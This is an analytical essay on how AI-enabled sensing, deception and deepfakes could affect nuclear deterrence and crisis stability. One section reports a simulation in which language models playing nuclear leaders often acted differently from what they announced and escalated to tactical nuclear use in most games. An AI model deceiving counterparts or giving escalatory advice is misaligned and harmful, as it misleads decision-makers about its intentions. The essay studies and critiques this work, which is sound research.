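In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021), a former American arms control negotiator, warns that large sensor networks, with AI to sort their data, could end this concealment. She expects all five of these countries to lose it at roughly the same time, in the early to mid-2040s. Commercial satellites that photograph the same spot several times a day have already begun to expose Russian and Chinese mobile missiles.

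Paul Bracken, an American strategist, made a similar argument in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). James Johnson, whom Lin quotes, adds that a state might be able to destroy such forces without nuclear weapons. A leader might find a non-nuclear attack easier to order.

An example with invented figures shows the danger. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 units in an all-out nuclear attack. If it strikes first, the enemy will hit back with its surviving missiles, and the country will lose 900 units if most of those missiles were hidden before the strike or 100 if most were exposed. It suffers that loss whether or not the enemy was about to attack. If it waits, its expected loss is 1,000 units multiplied by the probability of an attack. A leader who counted only the country's own losses would need to be 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking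 at a hidden force, but only 10 per cent sure before striking at an exposed one. The enemy can do the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to expect an attack from the other.

To disarm an enemy, however, an attacker has to find nearly all of the enemy's launchers. The table assumes that the enemy has 100 launchers and that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independent of what happens to the others.

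| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | almost certain |
| 95% | 5 | 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The defender is safer if each launcher's chance of surviving is independent of the others'. If one new technique finds either every launcher or none, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher also has a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all. But the attacker could not test the technique on the whole force beforehand.

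The attacker also has to keep up with moving targets. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be 120 kilometres away when a satellite returns four hours later. Even if a satellite sees the launcher at the moment the attacker fires, the launcher could be 15 kilometres away when the missile lands half an hour later.

### Geist's reply

Geist does not dispute that today's forces would become easier to find if their owners did nothing, but in Lin's summary he thinks it absurd to expect them to do nothing. When defences threatened ballistic missiles, states put several warheads on each missile and added decoys. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it, scattered strips of metal to confuse it and flew low. Geist expects owners of mobile missiles and submarines to respond similarly, using AI to design and test countermeasures.

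This argument is more convincing than the general claim that AI favours hiders over finders. On an ordinary battlefield, a side may lose badly if the enemy finds nine out of ten of its launchers, but a nuclear state that loses nine out of ten may still be able to destroy several cities. An attacker who knows this has little reason to strike.

The reply is weaker for small arsenals and for periods when one side is ahead. If the target has 20 launchers instead of 100, an attacker with an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one would destroy them all 36 per cent of the time. Countermeasures also take years to build. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* starts from the view that a disarming strike is nearly impossible now, partly because an attacker does not know where all the launchers and submarines are. It warns that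 a lead in AI could change this. Gottemoeller likewise expects an uncertain transition in which different states hold the advantage at different times. So even if Geist is right about the eventual outcome of the competition, the years before it could be dangerous.

### What states lose when they hide well

Geist and Blumenthal concede that successful deception would produce "a more jittery world". Governments would know they could not measure each other's forces, so they would spend more, stay on alert longer and wear out their crews. If two rivals tried to build trust by showing each other their weapons, each might suspect the other of staging the display.

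This kind of uncertainty could also drive an arms race. If two countries start with 100 launchers each, and take turns building up to 50% more than the other has to allow for hidden launchers, one will have more than 500 after four turns. Budgets would probably stop them sooner, but wouldn't remove the fear that led them to build.

The hider may stay anxious too. Geist and Blumenthal quote Bracken's remark that with deception "it is hard to prove it will really work". A government that doubts its own concealment may keep its missiles ready for launch on warning (firing before the enemy's warheads land), even though good concealment should have made this unnecessary.

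States can reduce these drawbacks by revealing how many weapons they have while hiding where the weapons are. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, worked roughly this way. Each side declared its missiles and launchers, and inspectors could visit bases to check, but submarines on patrol stayed hidden. Geist and Blumenthal's worry about staged displays is much more serious without inspections, because an inspector standing beside a launcher is harder to fool than an analyst looking at satellite images.

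Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that AI will have any single effect on deterrence. Better information about an adversary's forces and intentions can strengthen deterrence, and Lonergan treats opacity and deception as obstacles to getting it. That objection to deception is fair in general, but it applies less to hiding a submarine's position, because a rival can be confident that a country will retaliate without knowing where its submarines are.

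### Hiding a missile and faking an attack

In the example with 1,000 units, concealment raises the threshold for striking first from a 10 per cent probability of attack to 90 per cent. Deception that imitates an attack raises the deceived side's estimate of that probability, which pushes it towards striking. Concealment can therefore stabilise a crisis, but imitating an attack cannot, because it works only if the other side believes that nuclear weapons are coming.

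A state has little to gain from convincing a nuclear rival that an attack is under way. It might still trigger false alarms to tire the rival's crews or to disguise a real attack as another false alarm, and a third party might want to set two enemies against each other.

It is less clear whether a state can hide its missiles without also making it harder for rivals to tell if it is preparing to attack. Suppose a country's launchers leave their bases before 80 per cent of attacks and in 5 per cent of ordinary weeks. A rival that puts the chance of attack at 1 per cent should raise its estimate to 14 per cent if it sees them leave and lower it to 0.2 per cent if it sees them stay. If the country hides its launchers all year round, the rival can't tell whether they have left, so its estimate stays at 1 per cent.

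The rival has lost some reassurance, but also a source of false alarms. An estimate of 14 per cent would justify a first strike against the exposed force, where the threshold is 10 per cent, but it is far below the threshold for the hidden one. In this example, the loss of information is worth accepting.

That holds only if hiding is routine. A government that starts hiding its missiles during a crisis may appear to be preparing an attack, which year-round hiding avoids. Submarines are the best model because some are always at sea, so a patrol is not in itself a sign that an attack is coming. Missile warning would still work, since a missile fired from a hidden launcher produces a plume and a radar track.

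Decoys are more troublesome than concealment that relies on silence and movement, because they can make a modest precaution look to a rival like a huge alert. When real launchers prepare to fire, any decoy that does nothing is exposed as fake. A country with 50 real launchers and 150 good decoys would therefore have to make all 200 appear to prepare. The automated deception that Geist and Blumenthal imagine, which includes false radio traffic as well as decoys, could easily make this problem worse.

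### Could a false video start a nuclear war?

Dumbacher (2025) argues in the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that AI-generated video, images or audio could persuade a leader that an attack has begun. A leader might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an offensive, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on American allies. Deepfakes of wartime leaders already exist, including one from 2022 that showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons.

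According to Dumbacher, American officials who receive a warning of attack would try to verify it with satellite data, foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media. A forger could fake the last three fairly easily. But a fake video wouldn't register on the warning satellites and radars, because they detect heat from rockets and radar echoes.

Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, and a convincing video of missiles leaving their silos raises it to 1 in 100. If infrared satellites that would detect 99 per cent of real attacks show nothing, the chance falls back to about 1 in 10,000. A false video alone should therefore fail the dual-phenomenology check that Hayes describes.

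A fake video is more likely to succeed if it accompanies a real event. If Russia has just launched a test missile, both kinds of sensor will confirm a launch, and a fake speech declaring war could make it look like an attack. Radar should show within minutes where the missile is going. But leaders have no equally quick way to check a fake that makes a troop exercise look like the start of an invasion, and that fake could affect what they expect days before any missile is launched.

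A fake can also bypass the checks. Dumbacher points out that President Donald Trump sees deepfakes on a phone and sometimes reposts them, and that American law does not require a president to consult anyone before ordering a nuclear strike. Officials do fall for fakes on their phones. The Cipher Brief's *Deepfake War on Trust* describes how someone sent AI-generated voice messages in the name of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and got a few replies before security staff exposed the fraud. But answering a message on Signal is very different from believing in a nuclear attack that the military's own sensors do not show.

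Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They link to an online commentary and name nobody who acted on the recording. The case is some evidence that people will make such fakes in a nuclear crisis, but not that any government has believed one.

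Dumbacher, unlike Messmer, wants to keep AI out of nuclear early warning almost entirely, but that would not protect against a deepfake video on a president's phone. Two of Dumbacher's other proposals address that problem better. Congress could require a president to consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or to give intelligence officers time to check the information behind the decision. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, also looks to institutions instead of detection software for protection against deepfakes.

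Dumbacher thinks the United States can put accuracy before speed because it could still retaliate after an attack. Its ability to retaliate depends on submarines the attacker cannot find. A country that fears its hidden forces could be found has less time to check whether a video is real.

### Three language models in a simulated crisis

Some fear that AI would give reckless advice as well as produce fakes. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

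On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that player was told.

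The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time overall. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Gemini. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but at moderate stakes it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its opponents had access to this record but did not adjust to it.

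At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

Some of the apparent deception came from the accident rule. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign for its final strike and chose exactly that, but an accident turned it into all-out war. Payne describes the strike as a surprise that exploited the reputation GPT-5.2 had built by often doing less than it announced. In another game, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 chose only a "final nuclear warning", which another accident turned into all-out war. Payne counts this as a failure by Gemini to foresee all-out war.

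The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a player who gained enough territory won. Unlike the models, real leaders have to live in the country that the retaliation hits. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and some scenarios included a warning that the players' opportunity might not return. Payne replies that the models kept their distinct styles whichever side they played. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it does not show that any of them resembles a president.

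No humans played the same games for comparison. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. All three models in the study now have successors. Nazir and Imtiaz greatly overstate the result when they write that the simulation "proved" that AI systems ignore the taboo on nuclear weapons.

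Payne told Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, and that the concern is about models that advise human strategists. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also argues that governments are unlikely to delegate the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that human miscalculation is the greater concern. For judging models as advisers, the most useful result may be how much their behaviour depended on a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one, because it became far more willing to escalate. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not account for the whole difference. Still, an agency that tested a model only on slow crises would learn little about the advice it would give in the last minutes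 before a deadline.

### What rivals could tell each other

Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their missile warning procedures, and calls this a minimum step towards meeting their legal duty to avoid nuclear war. If Chinese officers knew what evidence their American counterparts needed before reporting an attack, they could avoid producing it by accident. As of July 2026 this was only a proposal. The Nautilus Institute, which Hayes directs, had to obtain the American missile warning instruction through a freedom of information request.

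Sharing everything would help a deceiver learn what to imitate. Governments could instead share the general rules, such as a requirement for two kinds of sensor, and keep the detection thresholds secret. A rival that knew about the two-sensor rule would learn mainly that deception is hard, because it would have to fake two physically different signals.

States have a longer record of giving notice of missile launches. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile test. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving this notice, since the 1988 agreement did not depend on that treaty. China had no such agreement with the United States when it fired a missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but it gave some notice beforehand.

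An attacker could announce a missile test as cover for a strike, but the announcement would hide very little, because radar operators can check the missile's path against the notice, and a second missile would not match it. The greater weakness of launch notices is that they may not reach the radar operators, as happened with Norway's notice to Russia in 1995.

Crisis channels are least developed between Washington and Beijing. Dumbacher wrote in December 2025 that the two capitals had no hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow, and NYU Development Research Institute's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines* adds that they had no framework for reducing nuclear risk either. This is slightly too bleak, since their defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. But the link is of little use unless both sides answer, and the Pentagon said that China declined a call in February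 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is a step toward the AI-focused crisis channels that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has called for. The incident channel might help if a faulty program raised an alarm, but it is not a substitute for a nuclear hotline. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Xi and Trump had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement.

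Nazir and Imtiaz also favour "default-to-delay", in which a warning system slows the response when it receives strange data. A state could adopt this on its own, but an attacker might send strange data on purpose to gain time. Only a state that is confident its missiles would survive an attack can safely accept that risk, so its rivals benefit from leaving those missiles hidden.

Even a working hotline cannot make a denial believable, because a government about to attack would make the same denial. As with Egypt's announcement about its reservists, the other side needs evidence it can check, such as the path of a test missile.
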